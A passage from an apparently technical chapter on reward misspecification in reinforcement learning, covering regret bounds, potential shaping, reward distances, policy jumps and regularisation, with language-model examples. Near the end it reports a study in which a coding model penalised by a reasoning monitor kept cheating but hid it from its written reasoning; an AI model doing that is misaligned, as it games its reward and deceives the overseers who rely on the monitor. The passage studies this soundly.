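Rescaling can tighten the bound further. A policy that is optimal for R̂ is also optimal for αR̂ for any α > 0, so the bound can use the α that minimises the span of R − αR̂. In *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) rescale and shift the costs to obtain potentially tighter bounds for approximate models.

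The table applies the bounds, without rescaling, to several proxies for the true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. When a proxy ranks two routes equally, the last two columns assume the agent takes the worse one.

| Proxy reward on A, B, C | 2ε/(1−γ) | Span bound | Occupancy bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.9, 1.9, 1 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
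| 2, 1.6, 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

For the doubled rewards (2, 1.6, 0), choosing α = ½ reduces the span bound to 0. For the proxy that swaps A and C, the occupancy bound is twice the regret because it leaves out the difference of 10 between the proxy returns of C and A. The occupancy bound is the tightest of the three, but it requires knowing π*, in which case the designer would not need a proxy.

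### Policies that are only nearly optimal for the proxy

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If the proxy return of π̂ is within τ of the best possible, the middle bracket of the three-term split is at most τ instead of 0, and

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ) + τ

The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* prove this for learned models in general, with τ as a separate fourth term. The errors in the reward and in the optimisation add up, so one can study them separately. Suppose an agent in the running example takes B with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. Its proxy return is 8.1, so τ is 0.9. Its true return is 7.2, so its regret is 2.8, which is within the bound of 2.9.

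A shortfall at every decision can add more to the loss than a shortfall of the same size in the total. *Upper bounds on policy loss* covers an agent whose every choice may be τ worse than the best one by its own value estimates. Such choices can add τ/(1−γ) to the loss, or 10τ at γ = 0.9.

### When the optimal policy does not change

Small reward errors often cause no regret, because the best action stays the best. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the action gap of a state as the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. By the value bound, a reward error of ε changes each Q-value by at most ε/(1−γ), so it can shrink the gap by at most 2ε/(1−γ). If the gap is larger than this in every state, the optimal policy is the same under R and R̂, and regret is zero.

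At the start of the running example, the gap is 10 − 8 = 2, so the condition requires ε to be below 0.1, the exact value at which the tie appears. If some states have smaller gaps, the policy can change only in those states.

This argument also holds with R and R̂ swapped, so a designer who cannot compute Q* can check the condition using the optimal values under the proxy. If the proxy's best action in every state has a value more than 2ε/(1−γ) above that of every other action, it is also the best action under the true reward. The designer needs only a reliable upper bound on ε. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) uses similar reasoning to speed up learning. An agent with an approximate model can ignore actions whose values in the model are below the best action's by more than about twice the largest error in Q, and the remaining actions still include a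 nearly optimal one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, doubling all rewards violates it without changing any decision. The condition also fails wherever two actions tie, since the gap there is zero. Xu shows that even then, a small enough change in the reward can break the tie but cannot make a clearly worse action optimal. Xu expects ties to be common in language models, where an action is the choice of the next token and several lines of reasoning may lead to the right answer.

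### When a proxy gain guarantees a true gain

Developers often want to know whether a training run has improved an agent, rather than how far the agent is from the optimum. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, give a condition for episodes of at most H steps without discounting. For any two policies π and π′,

J_R(π′) − J_R(π) ≥ [J_R̂(π′) − J_R̂(π)] − 2H‖R − R̂‖∞

The proof splits the true gain into (η′ − η) · R̂ + (η′ − η) · (R − R̂), where η and η′ are the undiscounted visit counts. The first term is the proxy gain and the second is the error. The counts in each of η and η′ sum to at most H, so the absolute differences between them sum to at most 2H, and the error term is at least −2Hε. The true gain is therefore positive whenever the proxy gain is more than 2Hε.

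With discounting, 1/(1−γ) replaces H. In the running example, an agent that moves from C to B gains 9 under the proxy, which guarantees a true gain of at least 7. The actual gain is 8. Moving from A to B leaves the proxy return unchanged but lowers the true return by 2, the largest loss the inequality allows.

Li and colleagues apply the inequality to language models that have learned to imitate example answers. Their proxy reward for each token is its log-probability under the fully trained model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through that training. They trained four models further on this reward. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4o as judge preferred their answers to those of the original fine-tuned models 57 to 67 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the proxy is useful, but it doesn't show that the guarantee applied, because nobody knows the true reward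 of each token and so ε can't be computed. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, the longest in their training, the guarantee would require a proxy gain of more than 20 even if the error were only 0.01 per token.

If a reward model instead gives one score to a complete answer, the whole answer can count as a single action, so H is 1 and a proxy gain of more than 2ε is enough.

Adding a constant to the reward can cause a loss when episodes can end early. Longer answers collect the constant more times, so a fixed bonus per token favours long answers and a fixed penalty favours short ones. Li and colleagues encountered a bias of this kind. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a proxy that adds them up rewards stopping early. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probabilities counteracts this. Without the subtraction, the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 60.6 to 49.8 per cent, no better than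 before the extra training.

### When the guarantees are vacuous

The regret bound is uninformative once 2ε/(1−γ) reaches the difference between the best and worst returns, because no policy can lose more than that. For rewards between 0 and 1, this difference is at most 1/(1−γ), so an error of ε = 0.5 makes the bound uninformative at any discount factor. Much smaller errors have the same effect when true reward is rare. With a single true reward of 5 at γ = 0.999, as in the earlier example, an error of 0.0025 gives a bound of 5.

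Long horizons also make the action-gap condition hard to meet, because it requires a gap above 2ε/(1−γ), which keeps growing as γ approaches 1, while the actual gaps can stay bounded. In an MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other, it can recover from a wrong action, so that action loses only a limited amount of value. Zurek and Chen's inequalities imply that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal values of two states then differ by at most twice the MDP's diameter. The immediate reward can add at most 1 to an action gap, so with a diameter of 20 no gap can exceed 41, however close γ is to 1. The condition can then hold at γ = 0.999 only if ε is below about 0.02, and at γ = 0.9999 only if ε is below about 0.002.

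Even a small regret bound may permit complete failure. Singh and Yee warn that heavy discounting can make a policy that never reaches its goal look almost as good as one that does. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps is worth about 0.005 at the start. If that is the only reward, an agent that never reaches the goal has a regret of about 0.005 and a normalised regret of 1, so a regret bound of 0.01 is vacuous.

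For learned rewards, the main obstacle is that ε is the largest error at any state and action, including those absent from the training data. A reward model that is accurate to within 0.01 on almost every answer but overrates a few strange ones by 1 has an ε of 1. The average error over the training data would be far smaller, but it limits regret only if the data cover what the optimised policy does.

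## Reward changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Two reward functions can rank all policies the same way however large the difference ε between them, in which case any policy that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the ranking. A regret bound that accounts for these changes can be far tighter than 2ε/(1−γ).

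### Potential shaping

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. It adds to the reward for each step

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over n steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

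The sum telescopes: what the agent receives on entering a state cancels what it pays on leaving. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This happens along every path, whatever the agent does. For every policy π and state s, therefore,

V^π_shaped(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping with a function Φ lowers both V^π(s) and Q^π(s,a) by Φ(s). Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states, so the ranking of policies does not change.

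In the running example, let Φ be 100 in the state for route B and 0 elsewhere. Choosing B then gives a reward of 0.8 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.8, and each later step on B gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −9.2. The later rewards add up to −82.8 after discounting, so the value of the route is still 90.8 − 82.8 = 8.

If this shaped reward is the proxy, its largest error is 90, so the bound 2ε/(1−γ) gives a maximum loss of 1,800, and the span bound gives 1,000. The actual loss is zero because the agent still takes route A.

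Now suppose the designer adds 90 for entering B and never subtracts it later. B's return rises to 98, so the agent switches to B and loses 2 in the original reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that, in reward functions written by language models, a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers.

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly can make it optimal never to reach the goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that moves along a row of positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, losing 1 per step, without discounting. If each step forward earns an extra 3, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 per round trip and can repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm got a similar result in 1998 when they rewarded a learning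 agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's example, potentials that rise by 3 per position would also subtract 3 for each step back, so a round trip would lose 2, as it did under the original reward.

### What "necessary" means

The standard theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It has two directions:

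- **Sufficiency.** Adding a potential-based term never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities and the original reward.
- **Necessity.** For any added term that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it.

A shaping term that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some environments. In the running example, a bonus of 1 for entering route A is not potential-based, but it only widens A's lead. If route B instead gave a reward of 1.05 per step, its true return would be 10.5 and A's return with the bonus would be 11, so the agent would wrongly choose A. A designer who knows the environment can sometimes use such a bonus safely, but a guarantee that holds in all environments requires a potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework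 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that people sometimes misread the theorem as requiring all useful shaping to be potential-based.

### Redistribution and scaling

S′-redistribution applies to rewards that depend on the next state. It changes R(s,a,s′) but keeps its average over next states the same for each state and action. Suppose an action flips a fair coin and earns 1 either way. Changing the reward to 2 for heads and 0 for tails keeps the average at 1, so no policy's expected return changes. The reward for a transition that never happens can change by any amount.

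This invariance depends on the transition probabilities. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the new reward averages 1.8, but the old one still averages 1. Two reward functions that rank policies the same way in a simulator may therefore rank them differently in the real environment.

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any transition probabilities, but it depends on the discount factor. The shaping terms in route B's rewards of 90.8 and −9.2 cancel only at γ = 0.9. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the same rewards give the route a value of −820 instead of 80.

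Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies does not change. It does affect an agent that also earns a bonus for randomness, since larger rewards outweigh the bonus and make the agent act less randomly. Potential shaping does not have this effect. Skalse proves that such an agent's action values also fall by Φ(s), the same amount for every action in a state.

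### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse proves that, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. This result assumes that the agent can reach every state.

The changes described above preserve the ranking of policies because each turns the return J into aJ + b with a > 0. Conversely, suppose two reward functions R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike. Their returns J₁ and J₂ are linear functions on the polytope of occupancy measures, and if two linear functions order all the points of a polytope alike, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some a > 0 and b, and the reward function D = R₁ − aR₂ gives every policy the same return, b.

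Every policy is then optimal for D, including one that takes every action with some probability and so reaches every state. By the performance difference lemma from the previous section, an optimal policy puts weight only on actions whose Q* equals V*. Under D, this must hold for every action in every state, so the average reward is

D(s,a) = V*(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′)

This is the average of a shaping term whose potential is −V*. R₁ therefore equals aR₂ plus a shaping term and an S′-redistribution term, which averages to zero over next states. Skalse reaches the same conclusion by counting dimensions.

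Only a small part of a reward function affects preferences between policies. The running example has six rewards, three for the choices at the start and three for carrying on. The potentials of the four states can account for four of these numbers. The other two determine how far the returns of A and B exceed that of C, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant scales both differences equally and leaves preferences unchanged, so all preferences between policies in the example depend on the ratio of 10 to 8.

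The theorem covers randomised policies, so two reward functions that order the three routes the same way can still rank policies differently. Route values of (10, 8, 0) and (10, 2, 0) for A, B and C both give the order A, B, C. A policy that picks A or C with equal probability has a value of 5 under both, which is worse than B under the first set of values and better than B under the second.

### Same optimal policies, different ranking

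Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. For example, the proxy from the previous section gives routes A, B and C values of (10, 0, 8), while their true values are (10, 8, 0). Both make A optimal, but they rank B and C in opposite orders, which is why the agent lost 8 in value once route A closed.

Skalse also describes all the changes that keep the set of optimal policies the same. Each such change uses some function ψ of states, which can be chosen freely. It gives each optimal action an average reward of ψ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) ψ(s′), and gives every other action any average reward below the value of this formula for that action. ψ is then the optimal value function by the Bellman equation, and the same actions remain optimal. The rewards of the other actions can fall by different amounts, which potential shaping does not allow.

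This weaker agreement is enough for an agent that always acts optimally in a fixed environment, but not for one that makes mistakes. Suppose the agent takes its second choice 10 per cent of the time. If it ranks the actions by their true values (10, 8, 0), its second choice is B and it earns 9.8 on average. If it ranks them by the proxy values (10, 0, 8), its second choice is C and its average true value falls to 9.

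Some distances between reward functions account for these equivalences. EPIC and STARC, for instance, replace each reward function with a fixed representative of its equivalence class before measuring distance.

### A regret bound that ignores shaping

The policy π̂ that is optimal for R̂ is also optimal for R̂ + F_Φ, where F_Φ(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the average shaping term for any potential Φ. The regret bound from the previous section therefore applies to every shaped version of the proxy, including the one closest to the true reward:

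J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2/(1−γ) × min_Φ ‖R̂ + F_Φ − R‖∞

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the potential Φ equal to −c/(1−γ) in every state, because then γΦ − Φ = c. The span bound subtracts the best constant from the error, which is the same as minimising over constant potentials. The new bound minimises over all potentials, so it is never looser.

Replacing R̂ with αR̂ and minimising over α > 0 as well as Φ allows for scaling. A linear programme finds the best potential and scale by minimising ε while keeping every entry of αR̂ + F_Φ − R between −ε and ε. The unknowns are ε, α and the potential's value at each state.

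| Proxy | 2ε/(1−γ) | Span bound | Minimised over shaping | Minimised over shaping and scaling | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 on A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| True reward shaped with Φ = 100 on B | 1,800 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward plus 90 for entering B | 1,800 | 900 | 90 | 9.2 | 2 |
| True reward doubled | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The unrepaid bonus shows how the minimisation works. Shaping can spread the single payment of 90 over the whole route as 9 per step, since 9 × 10 = 90. It can also shift the starting value so that the proxy overstates B by 4.5 per step and understates A and C by the same amount. The bound is then 2 × 4.5 × 10 = 90. Shrinking the proxy to about 8 per cent of its size reduces the bound to 9.2, just below the largest possible loss of 10.

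The minimised bound limits regret but not the change in optimal value. For example, setting Φ = 100 on B lowers the optimal value in B's state from 8 to −92. Computing the bound also requires the true reward, so it is useful for comparing known reward functions and for proofs.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar minimisation to training. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its worst-case return over a set of plausible reward functions, and an adversary searches the set for the worst one. Many of these functions differ only by shaping, and noise in the adversary's estimates can make the adversary move among them without finding a worse one. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only one function from each class of functions that differ only by shaping, chosen to minimise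 a measure of discrepancy. In their experiments, this led to higher returns in fewer training steps than earlier robust methods.

They also prove that the replacement leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, provided that the potential averages zero over starting states. Without this condition, the replacement can change which policy has the best worst-case return. In their example, two actions lead to the same state and have rewards r₁ and r₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The worst case for either action is 0, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case return is indifferent between them. If each pair of rewards is replaced by (r₁ − r₂, 0) and no later reward makes up for the amount removed, the worst case for the first action becomes −1 while the second stays at 0, so the agent prefers the second action.

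### Episodes that end

Summing the shaping rewards over T steps leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on the agent's final state. If a time limit stops every episode after T steps, shaping can change the difference between two policies' returns by up to 2γᵀ max|Φ|. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends this to potentials that depend on what the agent has learned so far, and proves that an agent optimal over k steps with such shaping has a k-step regret of at most 2γᵏ max|Φ|.

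In the running example with Φ = 100 on B, a limit of 37 steps or fewer makes B look better than A, because the later negative shaping rewards have not yet offset enough of the initial 90. With a limit of 38 steps or more, A is ahead again.

If an episode ends when the agent reaches a certain state, such as a goal, the potential of that state must be zero. Otherwise the agent keeps extra reward that is never subtracted later, as with the bonus for entering B. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change behaviour when episodes differ in length, because the potential that represents the constant is not zero in the final state.

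Setting the final potential to zero can make failure more rewarding in the short term than progress towards the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this side effect in small grid worlds in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. In one of them, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, in proportion to the remaining distance. Because the lava also had potential 0, stepping into it from halfway gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards cancel over a whole episode as usual, so dying is never optimal. Early in training, however, a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths.

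The choice of potential also affected how fast the agents learned. Agents with a potential based on the shortest walkable path learned to cross the lava faster than agents with no shaping, while the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. An agent could earn a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two cells, which is comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

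Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that has the original rewards and starts with its value estimates raised by Φ(s). The potential therefore matters for learning, and a good one is a good first guess at the optimal values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that even adding a constant to the potential, which shifts all returns equally, can affect learning.

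### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma describes a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko from 2012, which shows that the ranking survives if the shaping term at step t is

γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward must subtract the same potential it used when the agent entered. Suppose the potential of route B drops from 100 to 50 just after the agent enters. Under the correct rule, the next step subtracts the old 100 and adds 0.9 × 50, and each later step subtracts 5. After discounting, these amounts cancel the 90 that the agent received on entering. If the next step subtracts only 50, the agent keeps an extra 0.9 × 50 = 45, and route B appears to be worth 53 instead of 8.

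Bahrpeyma warns that this mismatch can occur when an algorithm learns from stored experience and recomputes only one of the two terms. Recomputing both with the current potential gives ordinary shaping at that moment, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to justify improving a potential throughout training, guided by a model that interprets images and text. Even an inaccurate potential preserves the ranking of policies if the terms match.

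Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's own current estimate of V*, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. This potential changes between training updates and not between steps of an episode, so it needed a new proof. They show that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1−γ)/(1+γ), and that the final action values are

Q*(s,a) − η/(1+η) × V*(s)

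The subtracted term is the same for all actions in a state, so subtracting it does not change which actions are best. The theorem's upper limit on η never exceeds 1 and is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. But values of η near 2 worked best across 40 Atari games, so the theorem does not explain the method's success there.

Other methods start from a bonus that is not potential-based, such as a reward for exploring, and try to correct it so that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an early way to turn any bonus into a potential that depends on the action and the time, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

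Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method that Bahrpeyma reviews, subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, scaled up to offset discounting. If the agent receives a bonus of 90 for entering route B and the discount factor is 0.9, subtracting the bonus ten steps later means subtracting 90/0.9¹⁰, or about 258. All returns are then the same as without the bonus, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

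*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method that aims only to keep the optimal policies optimal. It uses the agent's estimates of its future task reward and future bonuses to adjust each bonus, so that the best actions stay tied and ranked above all others. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy, and the ranking of the other policies can still change.

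## Distances based on values and on optimal policies

Shaping can make the largest reward error ε arbitrarily large without changing any preference between policies, so ε often overstates how different two rewards are. Alternative distances compare what the rewards lead to, such as optimal values, returns or optimal policies.

### What a distance should do

A pseudometric d assigns a number d(x,y) ≥ 0 to every pair of objects, such that

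- d(x,x) = 0;
- d(x,y) = d(y,x);
- d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric is like a metric, except that it can be zero for two different objects. A useful distance between reward functions must allow this, because R and 2R are different functions that rank all policies the same way, so the distance between them should be zero.

A reward distance should be zero between reward functions that rank policies the same way. A small distance should also guarantee a small normalised regret, which Skalse and colleagues call soundness, and a large distance should mean that a large normalised regret is possible, which they call completeness.

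### Five candidates in the running example

The table applies five candidates to pairs of rewards, where R is the true reward of 1, 0.8 and 0 on routes A, B and C. Its columns give

- the norm ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞;
- the distance between optimal values, ‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖∞;
- the largest difference in return, |J₁(π) − J₂(π)|, over all policies;
- the normalised regret, under the first reward, of a policy that is optimal for the second;
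- the distance between the two optimal policies, as the share of their discounted visits that differ, ½(1−γ) Σ|η₁ − η₂|.

| First and second reward | Norm | Optimal values | Returns | Regret | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| R and 100R | 99 | 990 | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01R and −0.01R | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| R and R shaped with Φ = 100 on B | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
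| R and 1, 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show that R and 100R are far apart in the norm although they are equivalent, and that 0.01R and −0.01R are close together although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues make this argument for the Euclidean distance, but it applies to any norm, because scaling two rewards down by the same factor shrinks the distance between them without changing how either one ranks policies. The distances between optimal values and between returns have the same problem.

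Comparing returns removes most of the effect of shaping. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, which is zero in the fourth row because the potential is zero at the start. Adding 1 to every reward would shift all returns by 10 and give a distance of 10. Subtracting the smallest value of J₁(π) − J₂(π) from the largest cancels any such shift, leaving only the dependence on scale. The resulting distance also bounds regret, by the argument for errors that cancel. For the first row it is 2, which equals the worst regret before normalisation.

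Regret does not depend on the scale of either reward or on shaping, but it is not a pseudometric. It is not symmetric. Route B is optimal for the proxy in the first row and loses 2 under R, while route A is optimal for R and loses nothing under the proxy. Regret also violates the triangle inequality. Let R′ be 1, 0, 0.8 and R″ be 0, 0.8, 1. Route A is optimal for R′ and has no regret under R. Route C is optimal for R″ and has a regret of 2 under R′ but 10 under R. In a chain of learned rewards, the optimal policy for each can therefore have low regret under the reward before it, while the optimal policy for the last does as badly as possible under the first.

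Measuring regret in practice means training an agent on the learned reward and scoring it with the true one. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad score may come from either the reward or the training. A good score also doesn't show that the two rewards match. In the last row, regret and the distance between policies are both zero, although the rewards differ on B and C. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues conclude that policy-based measures can't guarantee that a learned reward is faithful to the true one.

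Two optimal policies that are a small distance apart have similar visits, η₁ and η₂. Their true returns in the same environment are therefore also similar, because they differ by (η₁ − η₂) · R. A large distance gives much less information, because optimal policies can change completely when the reward barely changes.

### Where the policy jumps

Xu follows a change in reward through three steps. The first maps the reward to Q* and is continuous by the value bound. The second maps Q* to the set of best actions in each state, and the third maps these sets to a policy.

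The second step is not continuous, because a very small change in reward can remove actions from the set of best actions, though it cannot add any. A set-valued function with this property is called upper hemicontinuous.

Xu proves that the optimal policy varies continuously at a reward R₀ if every state has exactly one best action under R₀ and under all rewards close to it. If there are finitely many states and actions, checking R₀ alone is enough, by the action-gap condition. But if actions are continuous, such as a car's steering angle, the best action can change gradually with the reward.

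If a finite number m ≥ 2 of actions tie for best in some state under R₀, no rule for picking one of them is continuous at R₀. Dividing the probability equally among the tied actions still leaves a jump, because when the tie breaks in favor of one action, its probability goes from 1/m to 1. The total variation distance between the old and new action distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is then (m−1)/m, which is at least one half.

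These results do not show how often ties occur. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) train agents that take a description of the reward as input to adapt to new tasks. They report that small changes in the task usually change the optimal policy slightly, and that jumps are sparse. The geometry of occupancy measures supports the finding that jumps are sparse. The optimum stays at one corner of the polytope until the reward crosses a boundary where two corners tie, and these boundaries have zero volume in the space of rewards. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* describes a similar pattern across states, where policy changes are concentrated along the boundaries between regions with different best actions.

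A reward picked at random therefore almost never makes different corners tie, but rewards that people design often do. Xu's example is the automatic check of a final answer, which is used to train many language models. All lines of reasoning that reach the right answer tie under this reward.

### What a jump costs

The regret bound implies that if a tiny change in a proxy reward makes the optimal policy jump, the new policy loses almost no value under the old proxy, but it can lose a lot under another reward. Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 per step on routes A and C and 0.8 on B, and the agent takes A. Adding 0.001 to the reward on C makes C the only optimal route. Switching from A to C loses nothing under the old proxy and gains 0.01 under the new one, but it loses 10 under the true reward.

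If A and C also tied under the true reward, the same switch would lose nothing. The distance between the old and new policies is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the switch is harmful. In the harmful case, C was already optimal under the old proxy, and the agent chose A only because of how it broke the tie. The worst regret among all proxy-optimal policies was therefore 10 both before and after the change.

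Jumps can also be useful to designers. If several behaviours earn the same reward, a small bonus for the preferred one makes it the only optimal one. In Xu's example, a small bonus for answers in a required format could make a model switch abruptly to that format.

### Smoothing the policy with entropy

Entropy regularisation removes the jumps by rewarding the agent for acting randomly. The agent maximises its return plus, at each step, α times the entropy of its policy in the current state, which is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The Bellman equation then contains a smooth maximum,

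α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

instead of the ordinary maximum over actions, and the unique optimal policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α).

For two rewards R₁ and R₂, Xu proves that the total variation distance between the regularised optimal policies, in any state, is at most

‖R₁ − R₂‖∞ / (2α(1−γ))

The smooth Bellman operator is still a contraction, so the regularised Q-values move by at most ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞/(1−γ), as before. The action probabilities change smoothly with the Q-values, and changing each Q-value by at most δ moves the policy by at most δ/(2α).

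Xu describes the loss of return only in words, but it can be bounded. The entropy of a choice among |A| actions is at most log|A|, so the total bonus is at most α log|A|/(1−γ). The regularised policy maximises the sum of return and bonus, and the ordinary optimal policy's bonus is never negative, so the regularised policy's return is at most α log|A|/(1−γ) below the optimal return. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) analyses this loss more closely, along with the distance from the regularised policy to the nearest optimal one.

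The table shows the trade-off in the running example. The second and third columns compare the regularised policies for the true reward and for the proxy 0.9, 0.9, 0. The last two columns give the loss in true return when the agent trains on each of these rewards.

| α | Change in policy | Bound on the change | Loss, trained on true reward | Loss, trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
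| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.69 |

At α = 0.1 the bound is above 1, which is the largest possible distance, so it gives no information. At α = 5 the policy hardly changes between the two rewards, but the agent often takes worse routes under both. Regularisation makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward but does not correct those errors. At α = 0.1 and α = 1, an agent trained on the proxy loses about 1, halfway between the 0 and 2 that an unregularised agent could lose.

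Developers of language models usually add a related penalty, β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Xu notes that this penalty also breaks ties, in favour of the behaviour closest to the original model. The proof for entropy carries over with β in place of α, because the original model's probabilities are the same under both rewards. The resulting policy changes continuously with the reward but may still change very steeply. If β is 0.001 and a complete answer counts as one action, the bound reaches 1 once the rewards differ by 0.002.

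### Evidence from language models

Xu tests the theory's relevance in training experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that processes images and text. Three reward models scored its answers to prompts about safety, human values and general topics. The trained models Model-1 and Model-2 differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model. Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data lacked about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. In both comparisons, scores on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data differed substantially.

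The experiments show that such training can be sensitive to small design choices, but they don't establish that the optimal policy jumped. Xu calls the change in the safety reward slight without giving its size, so nobody can compare the response with a Lipschitz bound. The training also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and the theory predicts a steep but continuous response in that case. The third model involves a change in data rather than in reward. Random variation in training can also make two runs differ, as Xu acknowledges, although two training frameworks gave comparable results. Xu concedes in an appendix that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

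Xu's other evidence is mostly explanations of results that other researchers had already published. For example, Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Xu interprets this as a jump from one near-optimal strategy to another, but admits that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

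In another case, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about mathematics. Its share of correct answers rose from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, while the share that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. The training did not reward following the constraints, and this incomplete reward is enough to explain the trade-off, whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

Xu's theory also fits the success of a penalty that Aggarwal and Welleck used to control the length of a model's reasoning. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the penalty subtracted 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length. An answer 1,000 tokens off target therefore lost 0.3, which is not an arbitrarily small change. These cases do not test the distinctive prediction of Xu's theorems that a vanishingly small change in the reward can cause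 a large shift in behaviour.

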